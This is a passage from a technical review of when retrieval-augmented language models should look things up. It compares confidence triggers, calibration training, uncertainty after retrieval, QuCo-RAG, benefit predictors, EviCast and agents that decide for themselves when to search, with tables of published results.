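| Original | 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Original | 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Original | Always retrieve | 100% | 17.8 | 17.8 |
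| Supervised | 0.2 | 19.4% | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Supervised | 0.7 | 57.6% | 18.8 | 11.4 |
| Supervised | Always retrieve | 100% | 19.8 | 19.8 |

With supervised training, the system got 95% of the maximum gain from 58% of the lookups. This is one of the best results for any confidence trigger, and far better than random lookups would give. (The trigger also keeps whichever of its two answers has the higher confidence, which may account for part of the lead.)

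It is less clear how much of this the training achieved. The original model never retrieved for more than 30.6% of questions at the thresholds tested, so the table has no comparison at 58%. But Xie and colleagues also report accuracy for each tenth of the answers, ordered by confidence. The least confident 60% of answers contained 87% of the errors in the original model and 93% after supervised training. A threshold extremely close to 1 would therefore have let the original model catch nearly as large a share of its errors, provided that rounding did not make the scores indistinguishable. Training improved the ranking, but much of its practical benefit came from spreading the scores out so that ordinary thresholds worked.

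Some of the training examples also came from TriviaQA's own training set. The improvement may not carry over to, say, a hospital's questions, and the poor results on specialist medicine are a reason to check.

### Rewarding honest confidence

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, from April 2026, used reinforcement learning successfully by changing the reward. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, states a confidence p after its answer and receives a reward of 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when the stated confidence equals that chance (p = q). So the problem Xie and colleagues found comes from rewarding only correct verdicts, not from reinforcement learning itself.

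On 500 multi-step questions, the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.357 to 0.036. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. Two kinds of supervised training reduced overconfidence almost as much but lowered accuracy to between 21% and 22.4%. Temperature scaling left at least half of the wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5.

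This training made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, whereas the challenge prompt simply made the model doubt everything. Before training, the model was right 24% of the time when it was at least 70% confident and 7% of the time when it was less than 30% confident. After training, the two figures were 78% and 10%. However, the trained model reached 70% confidence on only about one question in eight.

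The same work also includes a version trained to emit an uncertainty marker while it is still reasoning. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. If q is the chance of being right, using the marker raises the expected reward when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), which is true when q is below about 57%. The reward thus builds a threshold into the model, but this threshold ignores what a search costs and whether it would help.

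A small classifier then uses the model's internal states around the marker to decide whether to retrieve. The combination caught 88% of wrong answers and flagged about 25% of right ones. But a similar classifier on the *untrained* model caught 86% and flagged about 28%, so the internal states held most of the information before training. Someone with access to a model's internal states might get a similar trigger with much less work.

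In the retrieval test, the model trained to state its confidence retrieved for 48.1% of questions and scored 41.6% over five question sets. The original model scored 25.9% without retrieval and 28.4% when it always retrieved. The higher score may not be due to the trigger, because the comparison changes the model as well as the retrieval rule, and the study gives no result for the trained model with retrieval on every question.

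On Natural Questions, the trained system scored 52.4% while retrieving for only 25% of questions, compared with 29.2% for the original model without retrieval. For retrieval alone to account for that 23.2-point gain, about 93% of the retrievals would have to turn a wrong answer into a right one. That is hard to believe, because always retrieving lowered the original model's score to 25.4%. The trained model must also have become better at answering, or at putting its answer in the form the test required. In the version with the marker, for instance, training raised the share of responses with a proper final answer line from 59% to almost 100%.

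Some confident errors also remained. The trained model was 90% confident that two French films came from different countries, because it had wrongly placed one of them in Belgium. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the version with the marker answered "golf" without using the marker. The correct answer was water polo.

### Measuring confidence again after a lookup

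A system that can search more than once must decide after each lookup whether to stop. By then, its confidence from before the first search is out of date, and so is any correction based on it. In Chhikara's experiment, the correction fitted before retrieval reduced calibration error after one and two lookups but increased it after three.

| Lookups so far | Mistral, raw → corrected | GPT-OSS, raw → corrected | Qwen, raw → corrected |
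|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| 1 | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| 2 | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| 3 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

(The figures are expected calibration errors in percentage points.)

The correction was fitted to answers the model gave without retrieved passages, when high confidence was unreliable. After three lookups, the model had the supporting passages, and its confidence was more reliable. Most of Mistral's answers then had a raw confidence between 0.9 and 1. These answers had an average confidence of 0.93 and were right 79% of the time, so the raw scores were 14 points too high on average. The correction lowered the average to 0.56, which was 23 points too low. For GPT-OSS, the raw average of 0.930 was almost exactly right, so the correction only made the scores less accurate.

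This helps explain why the corrected trigger declined so many questions. An answer could be right and well supported but score below 0.7. Chhikara suggests a separate correction for each number of lookups, which amounts to a separate threshold at each stage. This correction would require labeled examples from every stage and would address only where the thresholds are set.

The ranking can also get worse after retrieval. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out how an uncertainty score should respond to retrieved documents. Uncertainty should fall if the model keeps its answer and the documents support it. It should rise if the documents contradict the answer, or if the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. It should stay about the same if the documents are irrelevant.

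None of the seven uncertainty measures tested on two small models met all the conditions. Adding almost any text made the models more certain. On questions about less famous people and things, Mistral-7B's semantic entropy was 5.66 without documents, 3.26 with a relevant document and 3.73 with an irrelevant one, so irrelevant text produced about 80% of the fall that relevant text did. Irrelevant text had a smaller effect on Llama 2, whose entropy in the same three cases was 4.86, 3.19 and 4.37.

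A general fall in uncertainty after retrieval would be harmless by itself, because a developer could then use a stricter threshold. The fall is more serious when retrieval made a right answer wrong. In these cases, Llama 2's average semantic entropy fell from 4.19 to 3.41, when it should have risen. A trigger based on entropy would therefore be less likely to start a second retrieval after the first had introduced an error. The same fall could also cause errors in systems like the one Xie and colleagues built, which use confidence to choose between the answers from before and after retrieval.

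The evidence is weaker for wrong answers that the model kept. Their semantic entropy fell from 4.10 to 3.38 when the model was given ordinary search results, but some of those results may not have contradicted the answer. When the model was given a document known to contain the right answer, entropy fell only slightly, from 4.39 to 4.11, and the change was not statistically significant.

Soudani and colleagues corrected the scores by checking the answers against the retrieved text. They multiplied the uncertainty by

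1.20 − 0.05 × (old and new answers agree) − 0.05 × (text supports old answer) − 0.90 × (text supports new answer)

where each term in parentheses runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the original uncertainty is 2. If the model keeps an answer that the text fully supports, the multiplier is 0.20 and the uncertainty falls to 0.4. If it abandons a supported answer for an unsupported one, the multiplier is 1.15 and the uncertainty rises to 2.3.

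When a fact-checking model judged support, this method raised the AUROC of Llama 2's semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on the questions about less famous subjects. It can improve discrimination because it brings in new evidence, which plain rescaling does not. It needs a document to check against, so it can help decide whether to do a second lookup but not the first. It would also fail if the retrieved text were false. Soudani and colleagues did not test it as a trigger.

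Search agents, which choose their own searches over several steps, have a similar problem. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model on questions that all three got wrong. On HotpotQA, average stated confidence in these answers was 0.86 without search, 0.91 with search and 0.97 after training to search. Code-running tools had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, perhaps because a failed program is harder to ignore than a misleading web page.

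In longer tasks, confidence partway through can be even less informative. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence averaged 77% halfway through a task, although only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Confidence dropped to 65% by the end, still about twice the success rate.

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to report better confidence. They noted that under the reward 2p − p², a right answer with zero confidence scores zero, the same as a wrong one, so training doesn't push a model that always reports zero toward correct answers. Their version gives every right answer at least one point and no wrong answer more than zero. It cut calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% (relative), with accuracy close to that of ordinary training. The agents remained much better calibrated when they moved from a local copy of Wikipedia to web search. This is the most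 direct evidence that training can improve confidence estimates after retrieval, though the experiment measured final answers and not decisions to search again.

### What the next lookup would add

Even a perfectly accurate confidence score after every lookup would describe only the current answer, not how another lookup would change it. In Chhikara's data, averaged over the three models, one more lookup corrected a wrong answer in 17.7% of all cases and made a right answer wrong in 3.6%. Roughly half of the answers were right at any given step, so a lookup corrected around 40% of the wrong answers and made 6% or 7% of the right ones wrong.

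With those rates, the system should keep searching under the break-even rule until an answer is about 86% likely to be right, if the number of lookups doesn't matter. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if the operator would give up one right answer to avoid about 13 lookups.

The benefit also varied widely from one lookup to the next, which those averages don't show. On HotpotQA, the first lookup raised Mistral's accuracy from 39.1% to 66.6%, the second left it at 66.4%, and the third raised it to 83.0%. The other two models followed the same pattern. HotpotQA questions normally have two supporting passages, and Chhikara's batching put one in the first batch and the other in the third, so the second contained only distractors. A real search engine would rarely arrange its results this way, but in this case no confidence score for the answer after the first lookup could have revealed that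 the second batch was worthless and the third valuable.

Dong and colleagues found a related limit with ordinary search results. Confidence helped predict which questions would benefit from a first passage, but it was little better than chance at predicting which would benefit from five passages instead of one. When each question had its own pool of relevant passages, a system that used confidence to choose among zero, one and five passages did slightly worse than one that read two or three every time. The difference was 1.3 points on TriviaQA, with an average of at most two passages per question, and 2.1 points on Natural Questions, with an average of at most three.

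## Retrieval decisions that use other evidence than confidence

A confidence trigger misses errors when the model is confident in them, so developers have looked for evidence other than the model's certainty. Some rules use the fame of the question's subject or the question's complexity, and others use the training text or the retrieved passages. Many commercial systems let the model decide when to search. These alternatives catch some confidently wrong answers, but several, like confidence, predict errors better than they predict which errors retrieval will fix.

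### Popular subjects and complex questions

Alex Mallen and colleagues, who introduced the PopQA questions in 2022, retrieved only for questions about less popular subjects, because models recall facts about famous subjects better. This rule takes almost no computation. It can catch a confidently wrong answer about an obscure football club, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But it misses every error about a famous subject, such as the answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

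Adaptive-RAG, introduced by Soyeong Jeong and colleagues in 2024, uses a classifier to predict how complex a question is and selects a retrieval strategy to match. Complexity is a sensible guide to how many searches a question needs, since asking for the mother of a film's director requires two facts, but it is a poor guide to whether the model needs to search at all. "Who coaches Chelsea?" is as simple as "What is the capital of France?", but its answer changes far more often. Dado and colleagues add that a decision made before the search can't be based on what the search will return.

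Min and colleagues grouped their 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA by how often the entities in each question (named people, places and things) occur in OLMo-2-7B's training text. These groups allow a rough test of popularity. The table shows how the model did on each group, with and without a single search.

| Average occurrences of the entities | Questions | Right from memory | Right after one search |
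|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| 1 to 10 | 117 | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| 11 to 50 | 119 | 13.4% | 25.2% |
| 51 to 100 | 66 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 101 to 500 | 198 | 23.2% | 21.2% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 71 | 29.6% | 40.8% |
| Over 1,000 | 249 | 24.9% | 29.3% |

The model did worst on rare entities, but retrieval did not help most there. One search added 1.1 points when the entities never occurred in the training text, and 4.4 points when they occurred more than 1,000 times. Retrieving only for entities with fewer than 1,000 occurrences would give 22.4% correct answers, compared with about 22.6% when retrieving for the same number of questions at random and 23.5% when retrieving every time. These results come from one small model on questions that often need two searches, so an entity's popularity may work better as a retrieval trigger elsewhere.

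### QuCo-RAG and the training text

QuCo-RAG (Min et al., December 2025) first applies a rarity rule of this kind, then checks each claim the model makes.

1. The system picks out the entities in the question and counts their occurrences in OLMo-2's training text, about 4 trillion tokens. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia with the question itself and gives the model the top three passages.
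2. The model writes a sentence of its answer.
3. A small language model turns the sentence into claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Australia, capital, Sydney".
4. For each claim, the system counts how often the subject and object occur within the same 1,000-token stretch of the training text.
5. If any pair never occurs together, the system searches for the subject and the relation, and the model writes the sentence again.

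Steps 3 to 5 can catch an invented fact however confident the model is. In the *Polish-Russian War* example, they flagged a made-up name for the director's mother because it never appeared near the director's name.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference. The "best other method" is the strongest of six, including FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR and one that searches once per question.

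| Model and questions | From memory | One search | Best other method | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 20.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.5 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 29.5 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

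QuCo-RAG leads by 5 to 12 points. In three of the six rows, the next-best method was the single search, so no confidence trigger beat the single search in those rows.

The claim check tests only whether two names occur together, not whether the text supports the stated relation between them. "Australia" and "Sydney" appear together in many documents, so the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia passes. Both names are also common, so the rarity rule wouldn't trigger a search either. An outdated claim, such as that Elizabeth II is the British monarch, passes for the same reason. QuCo-RAG is therefore poorly suited to catching popular misconceptions and outdated facts.

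To measure the gap, Min and colleagues took 200 wrongly answered questions from each set and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The claim check had flagged 52% of these sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These rates probably understate what the check catches, because the sample leaves out questions where it led to a right answer. In 59% to 68% of the false sentences it missed, the two names did occur together but the relation was wrong. Min and colleagues do not report how confident the model was in the sentences the check caught.

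A stricter version also searches the training text for the whole claim as a phrase. It flagged 77% to 81% of the false sentences and raised the score by just over 2 points, but it needed 39% to 51% more searches. It would also flag a true claim in unusual wording.

It is also unclear how much of QuCo-RAG's lead comes from its trigger, because the method changes the search query as well. FLARE and DRAGIN can search for a wrong name from the draft, as in the film example, while QuCo-RAG leaves the doubtful object out. QuCo-RAG also searches more, at 2.61 times per question for the 7B model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 1.27 for DRAGIN. Extra searches alone can't explain the lead, since a system that searched after every sentence made 4.96 searches per question and scored only 21.1. But that system used its last sentence as the query, so better queries might explain a lot of QuCo-RAG's lead.

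The test of the rarity rule on its own raises the same doubt. Without the claim check, QuCo-RAG scored 27.6 with 0.76 searches per question, while searching once for every question scored 23.7. Both systems search with the original question, and the results by frequency imply that using rarity to choose which questions to search for should score only about 22.4. The other five points must come from some other difference between the systems. Min and colleagues neither gave DRAGIN the same queries nor ran QuCo-RAG's searches after randomly chosen sentences, either of which would have tested the claim check fairly.

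QuCo-RAG's main drawback is its index of the training text, which takes up 28 terabytes of disk space and takes about 100 hours to build on 128 processors. Anyone can query a public copy. Few companies publish their training text, but OLMo-2's seems to work as a substitute for other models' text. With it, QuCo-RAG beat the best other method by 14.1 points for Qwen2.5-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA and by 8.7 for GPT-5-chat. The count only includes exact matches of names, so a true claim about "NYC" can trigger a needless search if the text only has "New York City" near the other name.

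### Predicting the benefit itself

A more direct approach is to train a predictor on the benefit of retrieval. Dado and colleagues tested how well different signals predicted this benefit for two models, Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the range of correlations across the two models, three question sets, two search methods and three measures of quality.

| What the predictor uses | What the system must do first | Correlation with benefit |
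|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the question's words in the collection | Nothing | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Search scores and rankings, no training | Search | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Question and passages, trained | Search | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Internal states with and without passages, trained | Search, and process both prompts | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and the answer from memory, trained | Search, and write one answer | 0.36 to 0.69 |
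| Question, passages and both answers, trained | Search, and write both answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The better predictors need the search results, so they can't be used to skip the search. Every predictor available before the search was nearly useless. The best predictor needs the answers written with and without the passages, so it can only choose between them. The predictor based on internal states processes the question with and without the passages but writes no answer, which cuts the number of generated tokens by 82% to 95% compared with writing both answers. The system still has to run the search and process the results.

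What these predictors can do is stop bad passages from spoiling a good answer. Dado and colleagues used them to choose between the two answers and had GPT-4o score the result for Falcon3 with keyword search:

| Policy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 38.0 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| Always use the passages | 47.7 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| Choose by internal states (best version) | 50.1 | 53.0 | 78.2 |
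| Choose the better answer afterwards | 55.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |

Choosing by internal states gained at most 2.4 points over always using the passages. The gain tended to shrink with a better search method because it returned fewer bad passages to avoid. For Falcon3 on HotpotQA, there was no gain by the researchers' own quality measures once the search ranked passages by meaning instead of keywords.

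A benefit predictor could catch a confidently wrong answer, since a passage that contradicts the answer is evidence that retrieval will help. Dado and colleagues do not separate their results by confidence, so how often this happens is unknown. Training also takes a lot of data. Dado and colleagues used 24,000 questions from each set, all with known answers, and tested the predictor on the same kind of question. A hospital that wanted such a predictor would need its own questions and answers, and might have to retrain it after changing its model or search engine.

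### Forecasting for a whole task

Some developers only need to know whether retrieval is worth turning on for a particular kind of question. *EviCast* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the average benefit of retrieval using a small sample in which someone has labeled the passages that support each answer.

EviCast has the model answer each sample question three times, once from memory, once with supporting passages, and once with misleading ones. It then runs each candidate search engine on the same questions to measure how often the engine finds supporting passages. Suppose supporting passages raise the score by 45 points over memory alone, misleading ones lower it by 5, and a search engine returns supporting passages 70% of the time and misleading ones 30% of the time. The forecast gain is 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 5 = 30 points. EviCast recommends retrieval if the engine ranks supporting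 passages clearly above others and the low end of the forecast's 95% confidence interval is above zero.

A count of supporting passages is too crude for questions that need several facts. On two-step questions from MuSiQue, a passage with only the intermediate fact raised a Qwen model's F1 by 4.55 points, while a passage with the final answer raised it by 50.95. A second version of EviCast therefore treats the two kinds of passage separately. It made the right decision in 23 of 24 combinations of model, question set and search engine.

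Many such decisions don't need a careful forecast, though. In one HotpotQA test, retrieval added 41 points, so it should clearly be on. EviCast mainly saves effort when there are many search engines to compare. On 14 HotpotQA setups, its simpler version needed 96 trial answers, compared with 480 for testing each setup, and its average error was 2.75 points. With only one search engine, EviCast takes three or four answers per sample question, while a direct trial takes two.

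EviCast also makes one retrieval recommendation for a whole task rather than for each question, so either all of the task's confidently wrong answers get a lookup or none do.

### Letting the model decide

A model with a search tool can decide when to search. If it searches only when its confidence is low, it will miss the same confidently wrong answers as a confidence trigger. A model that searches whenever a question involves facts that change often, as Anthropic says Claude does, can catch an outdated answer it would have given with full confidence.

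Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how many searches were unnecessary. For questions that six models had handled correctly, they cut each series of searches short to find the fewest that still led to the right outcome. The models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%.

The excess is only about a quarter of a search per question, or a quarter of a cent at Anthropic's price. The minimum also relies on hindsight, since a model has to decide whether to search again before its current answer is checked. The figure leaves out questions that the models got wrong, where they may have searched too little.

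Searching did more harm on questions with no answer. Half of the 1,188 test questions were unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" or "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered recognition of unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most retrieved documents contain facts, and only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. A better confidence score wouldn't prevent this if low confidence always led to another search.

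Allowing more searches soon stopped improving accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini had an overall accuracy of 57.4% with no searches, 59.9% with at most one and 60.9% with at most three. With up to 19, accuracy was 60.1%, and each correct response cost about twice as much as with three. Adding examples of when to decline to the prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that six models recognized from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%.

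Min and colleagues also tested OpenAI models that could decide when to use web search. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1's exact-match score was 40.1% without the tool and 8.9% with it. Some of this drop may reflect wording, because a correct answer inside a longer sentence fails an exact match. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for instance, the tool lowered GPT-5-chat's exact-match score from 50.1% to 48.3% but raised its F1 from 67.0% to 69.8%.

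Models can also stop searching too soon. *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to give a guitarist's nationality. It found his name, Vivian Campbell, then gave his band's nationality without looking up his own. When the researchers asked the agent separately whether it could answer confidently, it leaned toward no, so it had a useful doubt that it didn't act on.

MetaRAG, from August 2026, trains agents to act on such doubts. At each step, the system randomly suggests searching or answering, and the agent reasons about the suggestion before deciding. During training, the system also prompts the agent separately about whether it can answer confidently and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The step counts as consistent if the agent answers when "Yes" is more likely or searches when "No" is. A wrong final answer earns nothing, while a correct one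 earns 1 plus a tenth of the share of consistent steps, or 1.05 if one of two steps was consistent.

An outside model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the agent should have searched again before its final answer. When the agent was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GLM-5.1 judged that 35.6% of answers needed another search after a standard form of search training, compared with 30.1% after MetaRAG. MetaRAG also raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 39.8% to 41.7%, and searches per question from 1.32 to 1.60.

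Without the reward for consistency, the agent was slightly more accurate, at 41.9%, but made 2.14 searches per question. The reward saved a quarter of those searches with almost no loss of accuracy. The step that makes the agent reason before acting mattered more for accuracy, which fell to 40.4% without it.

MetaRAG trains a model to follow its confidence, so it can do little about errors made with high confidence. If the agent's confidence is high but its answer is wrong, stopping is still consistent with that confidence, and only the lost reward during training discourages it. Qi and colleagues did find that other kinds of search training made a 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty a worse guide to which questions it could answer, with average AUROC falling from 59.5% before training to between 57.5% and 58.9%. MetaRAG raised it to 60.2%, which is still weak.

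### Always retrieving, with exceptions

Always retrieving is the only policy here that guarantees a lookup whenever the model is confidently wrong. She and colleagues recommend it for medical fields where nobody has checked the confidence scores, and it makes sense as a default wherever errors are serious and the search is good. It needs no threshold, training data or provisional answer.

Searching for every question is a bad default when the model handles passages poorly. In tests by Min and colleagues, one search per question lowered Llama-3-8B's exact-match score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 29.5% to 12.9%. Wording may again account for part of the drop, but F1 also fell, from 37.7% to 29.2%. A developer should therefore compare answers with and without retrieval on a sample before making retrieval the default. If retrieval helps overall but makes some correct answers wrong, the system can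 search every time and use a benefit predictor to decide which answer to keep. This protects correct answers and still retrieves passages when the model is confidently wrong, but it saves no searches.

A developer could save searches by using a confidence trigger only on subjects where tests have shown that it works, and retrieving every time on the others. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions on each of two subjects, with the same fix rate (50%) and break rate (5%) as before. On the first subject, the model is confident in 700 answers, of which 35 are wrong. On the second, it is confident in 650, of which 150 are wrong, as in the earlier example. Under the break-even rule, if lookups are free, the service should skip retrieval for a group only if fewer than about 9% of its answers are wrong. It should therefore skip retrieval for the confident answers on the first subject, where 5%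 are wrong, but not for those on the second, where 23% are wrong.

| Policy | Lookups | Right answers compared with always retrieving |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 2,000 | – |
| Confidence trigger on both subjects | 650 | about 34 fewer |
| Confidence trigger on the first subject only | 1,300 | about 16 more |

The mixed policy does better than always retrieving, with 700 fewer lookups, because on the first subject retrieval would change more of the confident answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

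A random sample of 100 confident answers can be enough to check a subject. If the true error rate among confident answers were 9%, such a sample would contain four or fewer errors less than 5% of the time, so finding four or fewer is reasonable evidence that the rate is below the limit. The developer also needs to measure the subject's fix and break rates, which determine the limit.

The check depends on how well the system recognizes the subject of a new question. A question about a drug interaction that the system files under general chemistry would get the wrong policy. Some facts within a subject also change. A model may pass a test on football history and still name the wrong current coach with high confidence, so questions about who holds a post now should go to retrieval regardless of the confidence score. For other questions, the developer would have to repeat the check after any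 change to the model, the documents or the search engine.
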